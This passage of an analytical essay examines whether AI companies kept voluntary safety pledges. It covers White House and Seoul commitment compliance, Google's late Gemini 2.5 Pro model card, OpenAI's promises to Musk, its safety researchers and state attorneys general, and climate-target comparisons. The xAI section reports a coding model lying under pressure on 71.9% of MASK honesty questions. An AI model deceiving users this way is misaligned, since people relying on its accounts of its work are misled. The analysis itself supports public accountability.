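The text covers only some models, and the criterion changed between the first two signings. The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. A company that trailed OpenAI could therefore release its best model yet without being committed to test it or report on it. The September version, preserved in the White House archive, instead compares a new model with the company's own best, so it also applies to companies behind the frontier. It still leaves out any model weaker than its maker's best, even if hundreds of millions of people use it.

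The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulation replaces them. "Intend" is weaker than "commit", and the text doesn't specify whose regulations count. A company could argue that a European or Californian law ends its commitments, and a critic could reply that only a federal law would. A change of president doesn't end them. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

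### What the companies could show for it

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the fullest attempt to check whether the companies followed through. Jennifer Wang and her three co-authors split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

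The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | What earned or cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither passed automatically |
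| Publishing reports on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two had agreements to share with the US government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Eight used outside testers, and two covered every risk on the list |
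| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | Most companies scored zero |

For the last row, protecting weights, the paper gives an average of 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its body. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies that scored zero but which gets all three points in the detailed score table. Either figure would be the lowest of the eight averages. No company other than Palantir got more than two of the three points, and Anthropic was the only one that the text says disclosed a programme to detect insider threats.

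The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports this explanation. The six highest scorers all signed in July and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI in the September group. Signing early therefore probably did little by itself. The high scorers are large developers that already wrote about safety regularly.

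### What a low score shows

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document. A company that protects its model weights well, and has good reason to keep the details private, would get the same zero as a company that left its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on reports, is mainly a promise to publish, so a company could fulfill most of the others without publishing anything. The researchers accept this but point out that some companies disclosed something about their security, so most of the rest could probably say more without helping anyone steal their weights.

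Points can also mislead because the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step, even where the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about companies' own claims of success. Salesforce said its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, met the commitment on outside reporting, but the company got no point because it hadn't said that the scheme covers its AI systems.

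The commitment to publish reports gives the clearest evidence, because a company that promised to publish and didn't has broken its promise. All 16 companies described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations. The other 11 may not all have broken the promise, since some may have released no model that the commitment covers. Even so, the companies were much more willing to describe their models' capabilities, which also helps sell them, than to publish safety evaluations.

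Other results fit the idea that companies complied most where it took little money or staff time. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by a US government agency. Marking audio and images got the highest average partly because many companies don't make any, but the eight that do still averaged 83.9%, so this doesn't fully explain the high score. Few companies could show that they test for every listed risk or watch for insider threats, both of which take money and staff.

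Bug bounties are an exception, because they are fairly cheap and work only if people hear about them. A company that runs one therefore has good reason to publicize it, yet half of the companies scored zero on this commitment. Neglect may explain this better than cost, especially as nobody was checking. It may also explain the scores for helping citizens understand AI, though that commitment is so vague that the researchers may have used a stricter standard than the companies expected.

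The study also didn't measure what the companies were doing before they signed, so the 83.3% score doesn't show whether OpenAI changed its practices to keep its word or would have done nearly all of what it pledged anyway. The researchers recommend that companies report, about six months after making such a pledge, what they did about each commitment, so that outsiders can tell whether anything changed. Anthropic already publishes a page that lists its actions alongside its commitments.

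### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul pledges, which the UK government announced on 21 May 2024 as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were more ambitious. The 16 signatories included most of the large American developers, as well as Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Elon Musk's xAI.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, repeats most of the White House list as "current best practices" and adds a procedure for dangerous models. Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explains how it will keep its models below them. It develops and deploys a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"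 if they can't keep the risk below the thresholds.

That last sentence is a pause pledge, and 16 companies made it at once. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. Governments and other "trusted actors" are supposed to give input on the thresholds, but the text gives them no veto. It also says that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case the companies will publish an update with their reasons. This clause covers every numbered paragraph, including the one with the pause pledge.

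The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by a nonprofit that tests AI models, nine of the original 16 produced one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had only a draft. IBM summarized its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu had published nothing. A later METR page, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds a final version from xAI and a framework from Nvidia, which joined after the original 16, but still lists nothing from those four.

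Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed, so they did not have to do anything new to meet the deadline. The other six had no framework in May 2024 and had one nine months later, which is better evidence that a pledge changed what companies did than anything in the White House scores. Some of them might have written one anyway because their customers or rivals expected it, but a deadline that outsiders could check seems to have helped.

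### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The company published nothing about the model's safety tests that day. Developers usually put this information in a model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how its maker tested it.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental". TIME reported that she said Google had already run safety tests, and that it releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback, and publishes a card at the full launch. But a few days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

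The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and was eight pages long with a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google replaced it with 17 pages that included results from specific evaluations. The new version mentioned outside testers without naming them. According to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google had also not answered a reporter's direct questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

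At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 report that three of them had not yet provided the agreed access.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 names. The letter asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which governments and outside experts had tested each model and when. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute and with outside testers, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode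 and Vaultis. The institute received the model only after it was released.

Google can defend itself against most of the complaint by pointing to the wording of the Seoul text. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did. They promised to consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and they set no date for the "public transparency" they promised. PauseAI itself says that Google broke only the spirit of the paragraph on risk assessment.

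The group has a stronger case under the paragraph that requires companies to explain "how, if at all" governments and others take part in testing. Google didn't say until August, five months after the release, whether a government had tested this model. The text lets a company withhold information that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial details, but Google's answer was only a sentence or two, and it's hard to see what danger it would have posed in April. Google could still argue that the paragraph requires a general account of its practice, not a separate one for each model.

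The White House commitment counts against Google more than the Seoul one does. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) raised the White House commitment in April, but the parliamentarians relied on Seoul alone. Google had promised the White House a report on every significant "public release" of a model within scope, with no exception for experiments. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals, which would bring it within scope even under the narrower wording of July 2023. The White House commitment also has no deadline, but its stated purpose is that users should understand the limits of the systems they use, and they had been using this model for a month by the time the fuller report came out.

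OpenAI was also late, publishing its safety report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool in February 2025. If late reports had become normal in the industry, that would help explain Google's conduct, but Google still fell short of what it had promised.

It's unclear how much keeping the promise on time would have set Google back. If the tests were complete, as Google said, it only had to finish writing them up. At most, it would have had to hold the model back for about a month, which could hurt in a close race but far less than abandoning a model. The threat of regulation was also small. In February, according to TIME, reports had emerged that Britain was delaying its plans to regulate AI. The theory that companies restrain themselves to prevent regulation predicts that pledges weaken when that threat recedes. One late model card is weak evidence for the theory, and its lateness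 may have been an oversight.

### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI did not publicly agree to the White House commitments, according to Fortune (2025), but it did sign at Seoul. In July 2025, five months after the deadline for frameworks, it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. The final version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August.

xAI's framework sets a numerical limit on what the company will release, which most AI pledges lack. xAI measures honesty with a benchmark called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model counts as dishonest on a question if it holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it. xAI set "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as its criterion for deploying a system.

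This limit is lenient because a model that lies on 49% of the questions would pass. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the benchmark has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the danger that an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing aims its makers never intended. If that's right, a dangerous model could pass the test and a fairly harmless one could fail it. The limit is still useful for judging xAI's commitment, because anyone can check whether a model meets it.

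Six days later, xAI reported in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that its new coding model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer every question that doesn't show a clear intent to do something prohibited. The company also said the result raised no serious concerns, because the model was for coding and it didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant. Drew reported for The Information, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, that the release violated xAI's own policy.

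xAI's reason isn't absurd. People mostly ask a coding model to write and fix software, and the test doesn't measure that. But a programmer also needs to know whether the model really ran the tests it claims to have run, so honesty matters in coding too. The sentence that sets the limit has no exception for coding models. And elsewhere in the card, xAI says that customers can use the model for general chat, which is why it ran the honesty test in the first place.

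xAI could easily have avoided the breach. The framework says that the company will "continuously review and adjust" it, and describes its thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize". A short amendment exempting coding models, published before the release with a reason, would have been consistent with a revisable policy. Instead xAI left the limit in place, released a model that exceeded it, and explained the score without mentioning the limit. Even on the policy reading, then, this was a breach. In xAI's favour, it disclosed the number that gave it away. A company that was trying to deceive people would probably have left it out, so xAI may have forgotten its limit or never taken it seriously.

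It's less clear that xAI broke its commitments to governments. The Seoul commitments cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and in xAI's own tests Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 in the biological, chemical and hacking skills measured. The limit on lying also may not count as one of the thresholds for severe risk that the Seoul text refers to. So xAI may have broken the framework it wrote to satisfy the Seoul commitments without breaking the commitments. On 31 December xAI issued a new document, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it says complies with California's law on such frameworks.

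### Drafting, and conduct when performance is costly

The White House text, judged by its drafting, falls between a promise and a policy. The companies "commit" to act but only "intend" to continue, and they name few amounts or dates. The Seoul text has stronger language, but the clause on evolving approaches makes most of it a policy that companies must revise in public. The exception is the deadline for frameworks, which is about as close to a plain promise as these texts come. The companies undertook to publish a particular kind of document by a particular event, and seven of the 16 didn't fully do so.

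Neither text gives much support to the option reading or the conditional reading. Neither lets a company pay a sum or provide a substitute instead of doing what it pledged. They also don't make a company's duties depend on what its rivals do, so a signatory that later blames a reckless competitor is using an excuse that isn't in its pledge.

The test of conduct is harder to apply because outsiders don't know how much money or time it would have taken to keep each pledge. Still, the companies known to have broken pledges could apparently have kept them with modest effort. Writing a framework takes a few people some months, and companies as different as Naver and Amazon managed it. To publish a model card on time, Google would have had to finish the paperwork faster or delay the release by a few weeks. xAI could have amended a document. On the option model, a breach that saves little money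 suggests that the company expected almost no penalty. These failures are hard to reconcile with the promise reading, unless the company honestly thought it was complying, as Google may have done. The companies also don't seem to have carefully weighed the savings from a breach against the penalty. In several cases, whoever set the release date may not have considered the pledge.

None of these failures tested the most expensive promise, to withhold a model whose risks are too high. A company that publishes its safety report three weeks late might still refuse to release a model that could help someone make a weapon, because far more is at stake. But the late report gives outsiders less reason to expect the company to refuse.

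Known breaches are also a poor way to rank companies, because a company could avoid them by making only promises that nobody can check. Outsiders caught xAI because it had published both a limit and a score, and they could measure Google's delay because it eventually published a model card.

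## OpenAI's promises to donors, staff and state officials

Google and xAI could have kept their promises with a few weeks of work. OpenAI has made promises that are much harder to keep. It promised donors that it would run a charity for the public's benefit. It also promised to give safety researchers a fifth of its computing power, and the main audience for that promise was its own researchers. Two state attorneys general obtained a third promise, to let a committee stop OpenAI's releases. These groups differed in what they could find out about OpenAI's conduct and what they could do about it.

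### The founding mission and the Charter

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's later suit, quotes founding documents stating that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would "seek to open source" it (publish it for anyone to use), and that the organization would not exist for anyone's private gain. "Seek to" is loose enough to allow OpenAI to keep a model secret. The language on private gain is firmer, but it describes a charity's purpose and promises nothing to a particular person.

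OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made this commitment because it feared a race to AGI that left no time for safety precautions. Under the Charter, a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

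Unlike an escape clause, which releases a company from its duties when a rival is reckless, this commitment gives OpenAI a duty when a rival is careful and ahead. OpenAI would have to stop competing just when winning looked most valuable, so few pledges in the industry would require a company to give up more.

However, OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. If a rival announced that it had a 60% chance of building AGI within 18 months, OpenAI could reply that the estimate was too optimistic, or that the rival's safety work was poor, and keep competing without contradicting the Charter. The Charter also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Until OpenAI signs a contract of this kind with a rival, the promise is made to nobody in particular and a judge would have very little to enforce. A laboratory that shared its research with OpenAI because of the clause could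 claim to have relied on it, but it would have to explain why it trusted a condition that only OpenAI could judge.

Musk had left OpenAI's board seven weeks before the Charter appeared. His suit was about earlier assurances, some of them made to him personally.

### What Musk was told

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office space between 2016 and 2020. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. According to the ruling on FindLaw, the other three seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. On 20 September he emailed that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word that he would like to continue with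 it.

Musk asked for a commitment, and Altman replied enthusiastically without explicitly making one. On wording alone, his reply is not much closer to a promise than the General Motors plant manager's hopes for continuous employment. But Musk had just made his money conditional on a commitment, and a donor in that position could reasonably take a friendly answer as a yes.

The suit also gave outsiders a private record of what one of the speakers intended, which they almost never get. In notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that if they were setting up a "b-corp", a kind of for-profit company, three months later, "then it was a lie". He evidently thought "committed" meant more than a report of current plans. If he had seen the nonprofit as a revisable policy, he would have had no reason to worry about lying, since he could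 have announced a new policy in three months. By the following January he was telling Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best" to remain a nonprofit. That is closer to Shiffrin's "I'll be there if I can", which still rules out abandoning the plan merely because a better one comes along.

OpenAI's official filings and contracts, however, fit the view that it didn't believe it had bound itself to Musk. Its 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him, and in its contracts with Microsoft from 2019 onwards it stated that the deals breached no obligation to anyone else. These documents don't show how others understood the mission. When Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard in 2018 about OpenAI's plans for a commercial venture, he wondered whether the big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its staff could "go build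 a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### What the court had to find

Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024. His lawyers tried several legal theories based on much the same facts, and the promise had to meet different requirements under each.

| Claim against OpenAI | What Musk had to show | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Implied contract | The two sides had an agreement, even without a signed document, and OpenAI broke it | Musk gave it up in October 2025, when the court made him choose between this and unjust enrichment |
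| Fraud | OpenAI's leaders made a promise they didn't intend to keep, and he reasonably relied on it | Musk dropped it just before trial |
| Constructive fraud | OpenAI owed him a special duty of loyalty and misled him in breach of it | Musk dropped it just before trial |
| Breach of charitable trust | He gave property for a specific charitable purpose, and OpenAI used it for something else | Dismissed as too late |
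| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI received a benefit at his expense and unjustly kept it | Dismissed as too late |

The trust claim was the most important. A charitable trust exists if a donor shows an intention to create one, hands over property and has a charitable purpose. The test therefore starts with the donor's terms rather than the recipient's reply. This helped Musk, because his emails were much blunter than Altman's. But a gift creates a trust only if its purpose is more specific than the charity's general purposes, such as a gift to a hospital "to support medical research".

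Musk said he had attached two conditions to his donations, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, told the jury the money came with no conditions. It helped her case that Musk's supposed conditions were nearly the same as OpenAI's own stated purposes, since a donor who simply liked those purposes would have written much the same things. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, didn't think this settled the matter. A gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust even though the hospital does such research anyway.

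A successful trust claim would also have led to a different remedy. In contract or promissory estoppel, the money normally goes to the person who received the promise, but here up to $150 billion could have gone to OpenAI's own nonprofit foundation. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. Trust law can thus protect the purpose of a promise when the person suing is not seeking to recover a loss of his own, as is usually the case with a safety pledge.

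A fraud claim would have required the jury to decide what Altman and Brockman privately intended. Under California law, making a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a promise made without that intention can be a false statement of fact. Brockman's notes were good evidence of intention. Musk's reliance on the promises was a weaker part of the case. He had given most of his money before the assurances of late 2017, and he testified that he had begun to suspect that year that he "was being swindled". But he kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

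Musk dropped both fraud claims anyway. The judge gave him permission on 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). Musk said in his filing that he wanted to streamline the case and concentrate on OpenAI's charitable mission, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026). As a result, the jury was not asked directly whether anyone had lied.

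### Rulings on standing, evidence and time

None of the court's rulings decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers assessed Musk's chances before trial and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her finding that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up". She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough, and cited evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. According to Fortune (2025), she also said that if the donations had created a trust, the balance of equities would "certainly tip" towards Musk.

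Later that year OpenAI (2025) asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a jury, arguing that Musk had no standing, the right to bring a particular claim, and that there was no trust to enforce. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who creates a trust has that interest.

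OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. The sponsor of such a fund legally owns the money, and the donor can only advise where it should go. The judge thought that barring donors from suing on this ground would leave a great many charitable trusts without an enforcer, and she ruled for Musk on standing. She found enough conflicting evidence on everything else in dispute between Musk and OpenAI to require a jury trial.

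After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a verdict on 18 May 2026. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it. Fortune (2026) reports that she dismissed the trust and unjust enrichment claims "as untimely". The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust failed for the same reason.

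Musk sued in August 2024, which put the cut-off at August 2021 for the trust claim and August 2022 for unjust enrichment. He argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. OpenAI could show that Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, though he did ask Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

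CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it substantive because the jury had found that Musk waited too long to sue. Savitt has a point, since the jurors had to decide what Musk knew or should have known, and they didn't believe his account. But they could have reached the same verdict even if they believed OpenAI had made a promise in 2017 and broken it in 2019.

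The verdict makes it risky for anyone who receives a promise to wait before suing. If a commitment is a revisable policy, a company behaves well when it openly announces a change of plan, but the same announcement may start the time limit for a lawsuit. A donor who gives the company the benefit of the doubt for a few years, while it moves away from its mission in small steps, can lose his claim before he is sure he has one.

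Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes a different appeal there, in a trade-secrets case brought by his company xAI. If Musk appeals and wins on timing, he will most likely get another trial, because no court has yet decided whether the trust existed. His antitrust and false-advertising claims, which the judge had set aside for a second phase, remained undecided after the verdict. Swift (2026) reports that the first trial probably did not make the antitrust claims easier to prove, because the judge took from it that there is plenty of competition in AI.

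### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control superintelligent AI, meaning systems much more capable than any human. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialized chips. Chips were scarce, and any given to the team were unavailable for training or running products, so this promise, unlike a report or a model card, would compete with the company's business for as long as it lasted.

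The pledge gave a number, but OpenAI didn't say how to calculate it. "Secured to date" seems to fix the baseline in July 2023, so chips bought later wouldn't count. It's less clear whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get an equal share each year.

These ambiguities matter a great deal. Suppose OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips for the next four years. A fifth of that is 10,000 chips a year, or 40,000 chip-years in total. If the company grew to 400,000 chips by the fourth year, a steady 10,000 would be 2.5% of its computing power that year. Someone who had read the pledge as a fifth of whatever the company owned would expect 80,000. OpenAI could also give the team nothing for three years and 40,000 chips in the fourth, and still claim to have kept its word.

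In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

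Only ten of the 48 months had passed, so on the most generous reading OpenAI still had time to deliver. But if it had planned to supply most of the chips later, it could have told the team's leaders, and their complaints suggest they knew of no such plan. Dissolving the team also made later delivery less plausible, though OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research.

In August 2024, after five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman wrote that "as we said last july" it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". But the July 2023 pledge was for research on superintelligence, while "safety efforts" could include work OpenAI would have to do anyway, such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT. The new wording also no longer limited the 20% to computing resources "secured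 to date", which might make the total larger. A company may have good reasons for spreading safety work across its teams, but Altman presented the new promise as the original one, so people who had relied on the original got no notice of the change.

The researchers who joined the team relied on the pledge most. The announcement invited them to apply, and the computing power was a good reason to do so, because experiments on large models are impossible without it. Like Priya in the invented case, a researcher who left another job because of the figure could at best hope for money through promissory estoppel, and not for the computing power itself. Leike's way of enforcing the pledge was to leave and say why. Leaving was a sacrifice for him and embarrassed OpenAI, but it didn't restore the computing power to the team.

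Hardly anyone could check the figure. The researchers knew how much computing power they had requested and received, but they needed OpenAI's total for July 2023 to calculate the percentage. Cloud suppliers might have known the total but not how OpenAI divided it. Only senior managers were sure to know both the total and the team's share. OpenAI's exit agreements also discouraged departing staff from speaking out by threatening the vested shares of anyone who criticized the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024, after they became public. A yearly statement of the chip-hours the team used, signed by an outside accountant, would have resolved most of the uncertainty without revealing anything about the research.

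### The bargain with two attorneys general

The third set of promises came out of OpenAI's negotiations with two states over its restructuring. States supervise charities, so OpenAI needed both Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it built up its charitable assets, to accept the change. In December 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with both attorneys general, and in October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said in a statement that she did not object, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

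The main undertakings that concern safety are these:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
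- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the safety information its directors get.
- Within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

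Unlike the White House commitments, OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general were part of a clear exchange. The attorneys general refrained from trying to block a restructuring that investors badly wanted, and OpenAI accepted conditions. If OpenAI ignored those conditions, either attorney general could go to court under the undertakings or the general law of charities, without having to show that they relied on OpenAI's promises or were hurt by its conduct. They can also demand documents, which the Superalignment researchers could not.

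Probably only the two attorneys general can enforce the undertakings. The ruling on standing helped Musk because he was a donor who claimed to have attached terms to his gifts, and the undertakings aren't terms of anyone's gift. If both attorneys general lose interest, there may be nobody to replace them as enforcers. Both are elected, and a successor may prefer to stay on good terms with a large employer.

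Some of the undertakings also depend heavily on the people who carry them out. The committee can halt a release but has no stated duty to do so at any particular level of risk. A director who wants an early launch can argue that it serves the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals, and it would be very hard to prove that the real motive was the share price. At the outset, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the people supervising the company were mostly supervising themselves. The rule about a second independent director, due by late October 2026, improves this only slightly.

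University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the Foundation formally controls OpenAI, but that in practice the company is a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. The undertakings give that shareholder legal powers that an ordinary investor with about a quarter of the shares would lack. It is unclear whether the Foundation would use them against a profitable product, and the question becomes more pressing as OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public.

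Neither attorney general appears to have sued to enforce the undertakings by early October 2026. That could mean that OpenAI complied, that an official raised a problem privately, or that nobody looked closely. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 would count as a use of the committee's powers only if the committee, not management, ordered them. The listed undertakings don't require such an order to be announced. The complaint that OpenAI broke California's safety statute is separate, although California's attorney general also enforces that law.

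If OpenAI had made its 20% pledge to Bonta in the memorandum instead of on its website, his lawyers would surely have asked what "secured to date" meant, and OpenAI would have had to give a figure. When the team's requests for chips were refused, Leike could have gone to an official with the power to see the total. OpenAI might well have offered only 5% on those terms, or nothing, because it could no longer have moved the chips to a product when a rival got ahead. An enforceable 5% could still have been worth more to a safety researcher deciding whether to join than the 20% on the website.

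## What companies paid for missing climate targets that fell due in 2020

Few AI companies' pledges have had a due date, so it is hard to estimate how much trust a company would lose by breaking an unenforceable one. Climate targets are older and more numerous. In the 2010s, more than a thousand companies set targets for cutting their emissions by 2020, and researchers have since counted how many met them and looked for any penalty to those that didn't.

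### How many companies met their targets

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) uses data from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which surveys companies about their emissions every year. The study covers 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020, ran for more than three years and applied to at least 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it buys. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Together, the companies directly produced about 5% of the world's emissions.

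A company counted as successful if it reported reaching its target by 2020, and as failing if it reported falling short. A third group of companies kept answering CDP's survey but stopped mentioning their targets before the outcome was due.

| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Got media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed the target | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
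| Dropped the target without reporting an outcome | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

Some companies replaced a dropped target with a more ambitious one, so dropping a target isn't always a way of hiding failure. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair. When 2020 arrived, Finnair didn't mention its target for that year in its financial statements, but it had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Even if targets are read as revisable policies, that doesn't excuse a company that stops mentioning its old one.

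Most of the companies that dropped a target would probably have missed it. Jiang and her colleagues could check this for some of them, which had promised an absolute cut and still published their emissions, and found that 63.2% would have missed. If the same was true of all 320 companies that dropped a target, about 290 companies missed their targets, rather than the 88 already counted. The pandemic doesn't explain why the targets were dropped, because only 15% of them disappeared in 2020.

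Companies also did better where cutting emissions was probably easier. About 70% of those in industries with below-median emissions met their targets, compared with 56% in higher-emitting industries. We would expect this pattern if companies treated their pledges as options, but also if they sincerely tried hard and some found the task too difficult.

### The missing penalty

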